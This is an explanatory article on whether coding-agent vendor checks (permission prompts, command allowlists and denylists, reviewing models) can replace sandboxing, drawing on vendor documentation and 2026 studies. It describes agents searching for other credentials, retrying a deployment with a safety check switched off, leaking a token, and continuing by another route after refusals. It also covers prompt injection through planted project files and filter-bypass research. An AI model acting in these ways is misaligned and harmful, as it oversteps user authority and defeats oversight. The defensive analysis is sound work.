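# Vendor safeguards for coding agents and whether they can replace sandboxing

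## How a coding agent acts on a computer and where it can be stopped

A coding agent is a language model that writes software, working inside a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and use online services. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are widely used examples. A developer starts the agent in a project folder, the *workspace*, and gives it a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a failing test. The agent may then take dozens of steps before it reports back.

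A coding agent acts under the developer's own account. "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too," Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, and on a working laptop that includes cloud logins and deployment scripts as well as compilers. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that a program should run with the least set of privileges its job requires. It argues that coding agents routinely invert this principle by inheriting the user's files, credentials and network access on installation and then reading text from strangers.

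Two kinds of safeguard limit the damage an agent can do. *Vendor checks* are the parts of an agent product that allow or block each action. With *isolation*, an operating system, a virtual machine or a network relay limits what a running program can reach, regardless of the model's output. Some vendors now rely on checks by default. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for Claude Code on several plans so that a second model, instead of the user, approves or blocks actions (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). The product's sandbox stays off until the user turns it on.

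### The path of one action

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests of a login module. The model can only produce text, so the program around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. To run the tests, the model emits a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool, here the one for shell commands, and gives the command to execute. At this point the command has not yet run on the computer.

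The agent program receives the request and runs the vendor's checks on it. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a harness may apply permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and a pause for human approval before a tool runs. A *command filter* compares the text of the command with rules that allow, refuse or escalate it. A *permission prompt* shows the user a dialog. A *reviewing model* reads the proposed action and approves or blocks it in the user's place. Developers can also attach hooks, which are their own small programs that run before a tool call and can reject it. If any of these checks rejects the action, the model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and, Anthropic notes, typically tries a different approach. A refusal therefore stops one action, and the check may have to judge another attempt at the same goal in a different form.

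If the command is approved, the program passes its text to a shell, the operating system's command interpreter. All eight products in *ParseGap* (2026) work this way; seven start a new shell process for the command, and the eighth, Roo Code, sends the text to the shell in its terminal. The shell fills in variables, may split one line into several commands, and starts programs, which start further programs. A test runner, for example, executes whatever the project's test files contain, along with code from third-party packages. The check covers only the original line of text, which may not reveal what these processes will do.

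Each of those processes must go through the operating system to open a file or make a connection. The system normally checks only whether the user's account has permission, and the developer's account usually does. A *sandbox* adds narrower permissions for these processes, and every process they start inherits them. A container or virtual machine instead gives the processes a separate file system, which doesn't include the developer's home folder unless someone adds it.

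Some of an agent's actions send requests to other machines. *Egress rules* limit which destinations the agent can reach and which requests it can make, usually by forcing traffic through a proxy, a relay that runs outside the agent's processes. Requests that pass the proxy reach a remote service, such as a code host or a cloud database. The service checks the credential in each request and the rights attached to it, but cannot distinguish an agent's request from a person's. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this problem with the desktop product Claude Cowork, whose requests looked to Anthropic's own servers like those of any other client. The last place to stop a harmful remote change is therefore the scope of the credential, for example by using a database key that allows reading but not deletion.

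Finally, the output returns to the model and influences its next step. The output can include text from a web page or a file, and that text can contain hostile instructions. Claude Code scans tool outputs at this point and attaches a warning to suspicious ones, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The warning is advice to the model and does not limit what it can request next.

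Coding agents don't act only through the shell, so a sandbox for shell commands covers only some of their actions. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands. The built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead, while hooks and local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which connect the agent to outside tools, run with the user's full access. To put all of these behind one boundary, the user has to run the agent itself inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar wrapper. Anthropic therefore says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs, though it can be used inside a container as an additional layer.

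### What enforces the limit

The two families differ in when they act and what evidence they use. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, permission decisions come before a command runs and are based on the command's text or a reviewing model's judgment of it. The operating system applies the sandbox to the running process, so the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests." Isolation does not need to predict what an action will do, as a permission check does, because the limit applies to each file and connection when the process requests it.

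| Safeguard | Place on the path | What it goes by | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Before the tool runs | The user's reading of the request | The agent program |
| Command filter | Before the tool runs | The text of the command | The agent program |
| Reviewing model | Before the tool runs | The request and some of the conversation | The agent program, on a second model's verdict |
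| Sandbox | While the command runs | The files, processes and connections it touches | The operating system |
| Container or virtual machine | Around the command or the whole agent | What someone has placed inside | The operating system or a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines |
| Egress rules | Where traffic leaves | The destination, sometimes the content | A proxy or firewall |
| Credential scope | At the remote service | The rights attached to the key | The remote service |

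Vendors can supply the sandbox as well as the approval checks. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has a sandbox mode that determines what it can technically do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask. On a developer's machine, Codex by default can write only in the workspace and has no network access. Of the eleven agents whose source code Barbaste and colleagues read, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw have no isolation of their own. The developers of an agent called Pi deliberately omit isolation, arguing that a partial sandbox inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary."

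A rule that forbids a certain command is firmer than an instruction to the model, because the agent program enforces it. Anthropic points out that instructions in a prompt or a project file shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program permits. The rule is still a check, though, since it is applied to a description of the action. A request to run a command outside the sandbox is harder to classify. Both Claude Code and Codex let the agent make such requests, because builds fail when a tool needs a file or a host that the sandbox blocks. A user, a standing rule or a reviewing model can approve the request, and that decision determines whether the command is isolated at all. Codex's optional reviewing model judges only requests that already need approval, and actions that stay inside the sandbox proceed without it. A sandbox with such an exit protects against an approved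 command that misbehaves inside it, but not against a bad decision to let a command out.

Isolation also has to cover both files and the network. Anthropic explains that an agent that can read the developer's keys and connect anywhere can send those keys out, while an agent with no network access but unrestricted access to the file system could modify files to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

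### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's account of its reviewing model gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and its essay on containment adds the user as another possible cause.

*Overeager actions* are harmful steps, beyond what the user authorized, that the agent takes to finish the user's task. One agent in Anthropic's incident log met a login error and, without asking, searched configuration files for other access tokens. Another saw a deployment fail a safety check and tried again with the check switched off. According to OpenAI, optimizing a system to complete tasks pushes it to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Such actions are hard to recognize because the session contains no hostile text and each step looks like ordinary problem-solving.

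An *honest mistake* happens when an agent gets a fact wrong. For example, a user at Anthropic asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. Deleting a job fits the request, so only someone who knows whose job it is could spot the problem.

In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a project's documentation or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of doing the user's task. Anthropic notes that a connector to a code host can pass every malware check and still load a document that contains hidden instructions into the model's context.

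A *misaligned model* pursues a goal of its own. Its actions may resemble those of an overeager agent, but an overeager agent is still trying to help, while a misaligned model may not explain its actions truthfully. Checks that rely on the agent's own explanation are therefore weakest against a misaligned model.

A *careless or deceived user* may approve a destructive command without understanding it or paste in a prompt from a stranger. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a friendly email with a ready-made prompt for Claude Code. The prompt included, among routine setup steps, an instruction to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. A reviewing model that judges actions by the user's wishes has little basis for blocking such a request, because the user submitted it.

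A check has to recognise each of these causes in a different way, by working out the limits of a vague request, who owns a resource, or where an instruction came from. Isolation does not need to tell them apart, because a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot be sent out from it. But isolation also does not stop actions inside the boundary, whatever caused them. More capable models may not solve the problem. Anthropic reports that they make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes around restrictions, which would mean fewer honest mistakes but more overreach by ingenious means.

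### Five kinds of damage

Safeguards differ most in which damage they prevent, so it helps to separate the kinds.

Loss inside the workspace means that project files are deleted or overwritten. A sandbox can't prevent this without also blocking the agent's work, because the agent must be able to write there. Much of the protection therefore comes from being able to recover files. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before the agent edits it. Codex makes the project's version history read-only inside the otherwise writable folder, so a sandboxed command cannot destroy work the developer has already committed.

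Outside its own project, a coding agent can damage personal files, other projects, shell settings or the system itself. Coding tasks seldom need to write to these places, so blocking writes to them is comparatively easy.

To disclose a secret such as a password, an access key or source code, an agent must read it and then send it somewhere, so blocking either step prevents the disclosure. Anthropic logged an incident in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Restoring a backup can't undo a disclosure. The owner of a leaked key can only revoke it, and someone may already have used it by then.

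An agent with valid credentials can change remote systems, for example by deleting branches on a shared code host or altering a live database. Anthropic's log includes an example of the first and an attempt at the second. A local sandbox treats such a change as a connection to a permitted address, and the remote service treats it as an authorized request. Claude Code's saved copies do not cover databases or deployments, so Anthropic relies on permission modes and rules to protect them.

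Harm from *planted files* occurs when the agent writes a file inside the workspace, where it is allowed to write, and another program later runs that file outside the sandbox. This can happen without the agent breaking out of the sandbox. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) calls these handoff attacks and tests for them by simulating a developer who returns after the agent has finished and uses ordinary tools in the same folder. Checks on the agent's actions may also miss the file. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, does not use its reviewing model for edits to files inside the project, on the reasoning that the developer can inspect them through version control.

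Files from an outside attacker can do harm in the same way. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had consented. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and so ran a command that a stranger had put in the repository. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts before reading project settings.

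### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and blast radius

The *miss rate* of a check, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. The *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. In an invented example, an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. A reviewing model blocks 8 of the dangerous actions and lets 2 through, a miss rate of 20 percent. It also blocks 5 of the 990 harmless actions, a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 percent. The model judges 993 of the 1,000 actions correctly, but this high overall accuracy is misleading because the 2 dangerous actions it lets through matter most.

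A stricter check misses fewer dangerous actions but interrupts users more often, and users who are constantly interrupted pay less attention to each interruption or turn the check off. The chance of a miss also grows with repeated attempts. If a check misses a share *m* of dangerous actions, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*. With *m* at 20 percent and ten attempts, that is 89 percent. Real attempts are seldom independent, however. A command filter that misses a certain phrasing will miss it every time, and an attacker who finds that phrasing can keep using it.

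*Blast radius* is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Suppose the 2 missed actions delete a folder and change a database. On a laptop that holds the password to a company's live database, the worst case is losing the developer's files and the company's records. In a container that has a copy of the project but no password or network access, the miss rate is still 20 percent, but the worst case is losing the copy.

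A working sandbox blocks all writes outside the folders it is configured to permit, but none inside them. It can fail because its code has flaws or because someone left something valuable within the agent's reach. It also blocks harmless work, such as downloading a package when the network is off. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It reports that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the potential damage grows with every new permission. In the invented case, a better reviewing model would make losing the database less likely. To rule out the loss, someone has to take the password off the laptop or run the agent where it cannot reach the password.

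## Permission prompts

At its release, Anthropic's Claude Code guarded against losses like the changed database by requiring a person to approve each file change, shell command and network connection. It could read files without approval. Anthropic considered this workable because developers can read shell commands and know which ones delete things. But the prompts help only if the person reads each request and can tell a dangerous one from a routine one.

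### What the user sees and what a click saves

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the program asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. A built-in set of read-only commands, such as those that list a folder or search for text, runs without a prompt. The dialog for a shell command shows the command and a short description, such as "Run the test suite". The user can approve it once, approve it and skip future prompts for similar commands, approve it and let the reviewing model take over for the session, or refuse. If the user refuses with a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. A refusal without a comment normally stops the agent until the user writes again.

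When a user chooses "Don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an *allow rule* in a settings file, and Anthropic says the rule applies to every later session in that repository. The same choice for file edits lasts only until the session ends. In the documentation's example, a user who chooses it for the test command also approves any arguments the agent adds to that command later. The rule applies whatever the tests contain, and the agent may have rewritten them since the user approved the command. Claude Code offers "Don't ask again" only when the dialog can show everything the rule would allow. Users can also write rules by hand to allow a command, refuse it or always ask, and a rule to refuse or ask overrides a rule to allow.

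A saved rule treats a past approval as a lasting preference. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn against interpreting repeated approvals that way. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Interviewees described clicking through familiar prompts out of habit or because a deadline was close. "Don't ask again" is a more explicit choice than a series of approvals, but a user may also make it in a hurry.

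Many Claude Code users now see few prompts because recent versions start interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor in auto mode, where the reviewing model approves or blocks actions. Users in auto mode still see a prompt if they have written a rule that requires one, and the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In another mode, the agent can edit, move and delete files in the working folder without a prompt. Bypass mode skips almost every prompt, and Anthropic recommends it only inside containers or virtual machines. Scripted runs start in Manual mode by default, and because nobody is present to answer prompts, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for approval in advance.

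### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's earlier usage data showed that users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97 percent. It takes this as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them, and says it noticed the problem within weeks of Claude Code's launch. One response was a sandbox where commands could run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox reduced prompts by 84 percent in internal use.

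The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 prompts concern dangerous commands. A user who studies every prompt and refuses only those 2 approves 99.8 percent, almost the same as a user who approves everything without looking. The real users approve 97 percent, so they refuse more often than the attentive user in this example, though some of their refusals probably have nothing to do with danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent works. The most common reason, given by 65 percent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 percent named a risky or destructive command.

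Anthropic notes that users reject 3 percent of permission requests but 39 percent of plans. In plan mode, the agent proposes its changes before making any, and rejecting a plan means telling the agent what to revise. Developers may reject a plan over an ordinary design choice. The gap suggests that people engage more with plans, but it can't show how many dangerous commands they overlook.

Settings are more informative, because a user who turns prompts off will not read them. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow an interpreter, which permits nearly as much because it runs whatever code it receives in a language such as Python. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares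 of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits arbitrary code. If they are shares of users with a rule, about half of those users did, or roughly 24 percent of active users.

Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure combines people who turned off all prompts with people who turned them off for one test command. The clearest figure is the 25 percent of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may run in containers, as Anthropic recommends, but its figures do not separate them. The approval rate counts only prompts that appear, so it does not cover actions that run without a prompt in these sessions.

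*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) addresses agents that run with more autonomy than their configuration indicates because human approval is a formality. To measure reviewers' attention, it suggests recording how long they take over each decision and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also describes testing for habituation by planting a wrong proposal among the real ones, seeing whether the reviewer notices, and blocking the proposal before it can take effect.

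### The test with 1,053 paid testers

For a test of this kind in 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

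The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the model blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the model allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
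|---|---|---|---|
| Model blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Model allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The model alone would have let 116 dangerous commands through. Requiring approval from both the person and the model for every command would have reduced that to 110, lowering the miss rate from 11.0 to 10.4 percent. That is a small gain for a prompt on every command. People caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands overall but only 6 of the 116 that the model missed, where the same rate would have caught about 16. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that some dangerous commands are hard for both people and the model to recognize.

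Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This decline is direct evidence of fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure. Testers still let through about 83 percent of dangerous commands early on, so shorter sessions or occasional breaks would not have made them reliable.

Each tester saw one dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. This simulates a sudden attack fairly well, but it simulates an overeager agent less well, because that agent's harmful step grows out of the task and looks reasonable in context. People and the model might both miss more steps of that kind.

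The testers also had no files or colleagues of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read closely than a developer working near a live database. The 13.6 percent may therefore understate what developers catch in their own projects, although being evaluated could have made the testers more careful. Even if developers caught three times as many, they would reach only 41 percent, less than half the model's rate. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates from this study, so it is unclear how many harmless requests the testers or the model would have refused.

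Anthropic commissioned the test, wrote the prompts it was testing against, and published the result in the post announcing auto mode as the default. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and the four cells of the table are consistent. But Anthropic had a product to promote and chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and a different choice could shift both rates.

The same post compares manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of a damaged production system, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Unlike the tester study, these sessions involve real work, but users mostly chose their own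 mode. People may approve by hand because their work is riskier, and that alone would raise their rate of harm among flagged sessions.

### Independent evidence

People did much better in an independent experiment, though under much easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach.

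Overreach made up 39 percent of the requests, so refusing was routine. Participants also faced only 18 decisions, each described in plain language. They clearly weighed the consequences. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 7 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Users of coding agents have a harder task because they see more prompts, a smaller share of which are dangerous, and must decipher shell commands.

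Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts, and neither led people to block more overreach. In one group, a model approved the routine actions and sent the other 10 to the user, including all 7 overreach actions. Users approved 46 percent of the overreach, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided everything. In another group, 35 people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved 67 percent of the overreach they were asked about. Yan compared whole designs and so can't say which feature caused the difference. But the first result shows that a model can flag every overreach action and still prevent only about half of them if a tired or trusting user makes the final decision.

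Developers report similar habits in surveys. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. But about 77 percent look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56 percent said they would never grant administrator rights. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether that approach complied with the refusals.

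Wu and colleagues found that 64 percent of their 203 respondents often approve at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who check most or all of the agent's code closely were only slightly less likely to often approve some type of action without close review, at 61 percent compared with 67 percent of the others. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, the share was 70 percent, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users could both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

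Both surveys rely on volunteers' self-reports. People usually overstate their diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably below the 47.7 percent who claim to be. The surveys are also more reliable evidence of what users pay attention to than of how often they approve something dangerous, because approving a familiar, low-risk command at a glance can be sensible.

There is more data on how reviewers' behaviour changes over time, although it concerns finished code instead of live actions. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) written by coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8 percent in the later half. The number of comments per review fell by 22 percent from reviewers' first reviews to their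 latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

The figures in Yu and colleagues' study fit habituation, but they would also fit reviewers who had learned, correctly, that the code was improving. The researchers favour habituation because a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reason could approve more while checking just as closely. But such a reviewer would also have good reason to spend less time on the code, and better code needs fewer comments. The agents received updates during the period, so their code may have improved, and the study did not measure code quality directly.

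### Settings that took effect before consent

Permission prompts can't stop code that runs before the first prompt appears. Claude Code asks developers whether they trust an unfamiliar folder when they open it, but the three startup flaws, which Anthropic has since fixed, let code run before that question appeared. A developer who had fetched a stranger's proposed change just to read it could end up running the stranger's code.

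Anthropic advises makers of similar tools to treat opening a project or loading its configuration with the same suspicion as a request from the internet. Claude Code also ignores a project's settings file if the file would start a session in auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded repository can't turn off manual approval that way. Teams can still share permission rules through a repository, so a user who trusts a folder may also be accepting standing approvals that somebody else wrote, which can remove later prompts.

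### When manual review is worth the time

Yan's participants averaged 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, a developer with 200 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on them. Unfamiliar shell commands would add to that, because they take longer to read than a plain sentence about a lounge pass. The tester study suggests that most of this effort would be wasted on commands that a reviewing model has already passed.

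Careful review makes more sense for a few actions that are hard to undo and whose safety depends on something the developer knows. Only someone on the team may know that a database is live, or that a job with a familiar name belongs to a colleague. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its documentation also describes how to use a rule to require a prompt, even in auto mode, before the agent publishes code to a shared repository or opens a pull request. A prompt that appears twice a day is more likely to be read properly than one that appears every ten seconds, though no study cited here has measured how developers respond to such infrequent prompts.

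The content of the prompt probably also matters. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review, though they may simply be more careful in general. The idea that showing an action's effects in advance would improve decisions remains a hypothesis in their paper. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also state whether and how an action can be reversed, and require extra confirmation if it can't. Developers could then reserve careful reading for requests with permanent consequences.

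Reviewing a plan also uses attention efficiently, since one decision covers the whole approach before any edits. It can catch a misunderstood task, the problem developers most often step in to correct. But approving a plan in Claude Code also ends plan mode, and one of the approval options runs the remaining work in auto mode. A developer who chooses that option has approved the plan without seeing the commands that will carry it out.

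Experienced users of Claude Code tend to watch the agent instead of approving each step. Anthropic found that they auto-approve about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. Watching works well when an agent is drifting into a poor design, because a minute's delay does little harm. It is a poor defence against a single command that deletes a folder or sends out a secret key, because the damage may be complete before the user can interrupt. Anthropic adds that drift becomes harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands and as users run several agents at once.

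Permission prompts depend on the user understanding the request. Claude Cowork's typical user is not a programmer, so Anthropic decided that it could not expect users to judge shell commands and ran the first version inside a virtual machine.

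## Command allowlists and denylists

A command filter handles routine commands without asking the user, by applying rules that the user, the project or the vendor wrote in advance. An *allowlist* contains commands that may run without a prompt, and a *denylist* contains commands the program must refuse. Commands on neither list go to the user or to a reviewing model. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes this arrangement as common practice among agents that work through a terminal.

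### How a filter reaches a verdict

A command filter splits each line into the separate commands the shell would run before checking them. If it checked only the start of the line, a user who had allowed the project's test command would also have allowed a line that runs the tests and then deletes a folder. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a line runs without a prompt only if every command in it is allowed, and one command that matches a deny rule blocks the whole line. Claude Code also strips certain wrappers, such as a utility that puts a time limit on another program, so a rule about the test command still applies when the agent adds a time limit.

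Next, the filter compares each part with the rules. Claude Code's rules are text patterns in which an asterisk stands for any text. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex treats a command as a list of words and compares the first few with a fixed sequence, such as the program's name and its subcommand. Gemini CLI can also match the beginning of a command. Each of its rules has a decision and a priority number, according to Google's *Policy engine*.

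Several rules can match the same command. Claude Code ignores how specific they are, so a narrow permission can't override a broad refusal. Codex applies the strictest decision among the matching rules. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) likewise says that no later safeguard in the agent program, such as a hook or a reviewing model, should turn a refusal or a required prompt into permission. But it puts less emphasis on the rules than on how the filter reads a command, because the filter has to interpret it the way the shell will.

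Some commands are too complex for the filter to parse. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks about a command it can't fully parse instead of treating it as read-only. Codex splits only scripts made of plain words and simple connectors. If a script contains variables, wildcards or loops, Codex applies the rules to the script as a whole, so permission for one command inside it does not extend to the rest. This caution helps less with refusals than with permissions, because a filter can't match a refusal rule to a command its parser failed to find.

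The effect of an allow rule also depends on the product. In Claude Code, it removes the prompt, while in Codex it also lets the command run outside the sandbox, so an overly broad rule removes the isolation as well. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's own engineers let Codex run common harmless commands outside the sandbox without approval, with rules that can block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them.

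### Why the text doesn't determine the effect

A filter can parse a command correctly and still misjudge what it will do, partly because the shell expands variables and wildcards only after the filter has approved or rejected the command. Claude Code asks for approval before running some otherwise read-only commands that contain a wildcard, because the wildcard could expand into an option that deletes files.

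Each program interprets its own arguments. A utility for displaying or sorting text may also have an option that writes a file or starts another program, and a rule that permits the utility by name usually permits that option too. A rule that permits an interpreter permits any code, and such rules are common among Claude Code users.

A command can also run code that does not appear in its text, as a test runner does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) points out that an approver who sees only the text sees the same thing whether that code is harmless or destructive. It proposes judging the command's effects instead, using a system that runs each proposed command once in a container whose state has been saved and traces its requests to the operating system before the agent receives any result. This approach still needs isolation, because the trial run could otherwise do the damage it is meant to reveal.

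More detailed rules don't solve the problem. Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments fragile. For example, a rule might permit downloads from only one site, but the filter checks the address as written, and a server can then redirect the request elsewhere. Rules that forbid reading a file cover Claude Code's built-in file tools and the file commands it recognizes, but not a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic says a rule that blocks a command or requires approval for it covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program." It directs users to the sandbox for limits that don't depend on the command's text.

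### What denylists and allowlists miss

To block an operation completely, a denylist must include every command that can perform it. Chen and Lin tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects using Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, covering seven file operations, including reading, deleting and copying. When a list blocked at least one command for an operation, they checked whether other commands could do the same thing. A language model proposed candidates, and the researchers ran each one in a sandbox and counted only those that produced the effect. Depending on the operation, 69.0 to 98.6 percent of the lists missed at least one command.

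Developers were more likely to miss less popular commands. They also often left out commands with several uses, which Chen and Lin attribute to the commands' value in ordinary work. Most of the missed commands had short public documentation describing the operation, so hidden features were not the main cause. Completing the lists is impractical because, to block file reading fully, a developer would have to add 217 commands on average, including many that agents need for harmless tasks.

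Chen and Lin infer a list's purpose from its contents, which may overstate what the developer wanted. A developer who blocks the most familiar deletion command may only want to prevent a common accident, and the list can do that while leaving other methods open. The study assumes a much harder case, in which an attacker knows the list and controls the commands the agent proposes. An overeager agent falls between the two, because after a refusal it may try another way to finish the task and find a gap in the list without looking for one.

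A command that a denylist misses may still trigger a prompt. But Chen and Lin consider prompts weak protection, and Anthropic's study of paid testers supports their view.

An allowlist is safer than a denylist when its writer forgets something, since a missing entry only causes an extra prompt. The risk comes from entries that permit more than the writer realizes. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, found this problem with broad entries, even when the commands looked harmless. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes the sandbox the company built instead of a much more detailed allowlist. Commands in the sandbox run automatically but have no network access by default and can write only to the workspace and a temporary folder.

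### Testing verdicts against effects

*ParseGap*, a preprint from November 2026, measured how often filters approve commands that break the filters' own rules. The researchers gave each test command to the unmodified filters of eight coding agents. They also ran the command in Bash, inside a container without network access, and recorded which programs started and which files changed. They counted a violation when a filter allowed a command whose effects broke its rules.

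In one set of 55 tests, the policy allowed only reading and inspection. Every command used programs on the allowlist, but its arguments or settings made one of them write a file or launch another program. The eight filters allowed between 9 and 47 of the 55 commands, and six allowed at least 39. More accurate parsing would not have helped, because the filters correctly identified which programs the shell would run. A separate set of 968 attack commands also tested parsing. The strictest filter on that set allowed fewer than 1 percent of those commands, but it allowed 20 of the 55.

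Codex's read-only sandbox, tested without any allow rules, prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases. The comparison is inexact because a filter could also fail by allowing a forbidden program to start, while the sandbox score counted only file changes. A read-only sandbox is also too strict for an agent that has to edit code. When the sandbox allowed writes to the workspace, about 4 of the 55 commands changed files there, but none of the 968 attack commands changed the monitored files outside it.

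The researchers traced the violations to 17 causes. Fifteen were defects, including seven in which a filter parsed a command differently from the shell, and the other two were permissive default settings for runs without a user present. One parsing defect was in an open-source component that two of the products share, so a single error can undermine several vendors' rules.

To check that these gaps mattered in complete products, the researchers ran all eight agents with two current models. The forbidden effect occurred in 56 of 66 trials with restrictions configured. The prompts asked for the test commands directly, so these trials show what the products would allow, not how often an agent would propose such commands in normal work. In a smaller test of two products, the instructions came from the project's documentation. One model produced the effect in 9 of 9 attempts and the other in 3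 of 9. The filters were the same for both, so the difference came from how readily each model followed the planted instructions.

The eight products did not include Claude Code, and the study left out closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking. Known flaws also exist outside the tested versions. *ParseGap* counts 171 public security advisories about bypassed shell approvals between July 2025 and October 2026, 113 of them for a single open-source agent.

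The researchers reported the new defects to the affected vendors and maintainers on 22 November 2026 and gave them 90 days, until 20 February 2027, before full disclosure. The preprint records no vendor replies or fixes. Two of the eight products had already stopped active development, so users of those versions may never receive a fix.

### The cost of a stricter filter

A filter can miss fewer commands that break its policy by asking the user about more commands. *ParseGap* tested this on 161 harmless read-only commands and 316 commands that went beyond a read-only policy. Four filters asked about no more than 6 of the harmless commands, but allowed 12 to 53 of the others. The two strictest allowed 2 each, but asked about 28 and 37 of the harmless ones. The 316 commands include ordinary file changes as well as dangerous commands, so not every miss would have caused damage. The stricter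 filters would interrupt a user about once for every four to six harmless commands, which makes the user less likely to read each prompt.

### Running exactly what was approved

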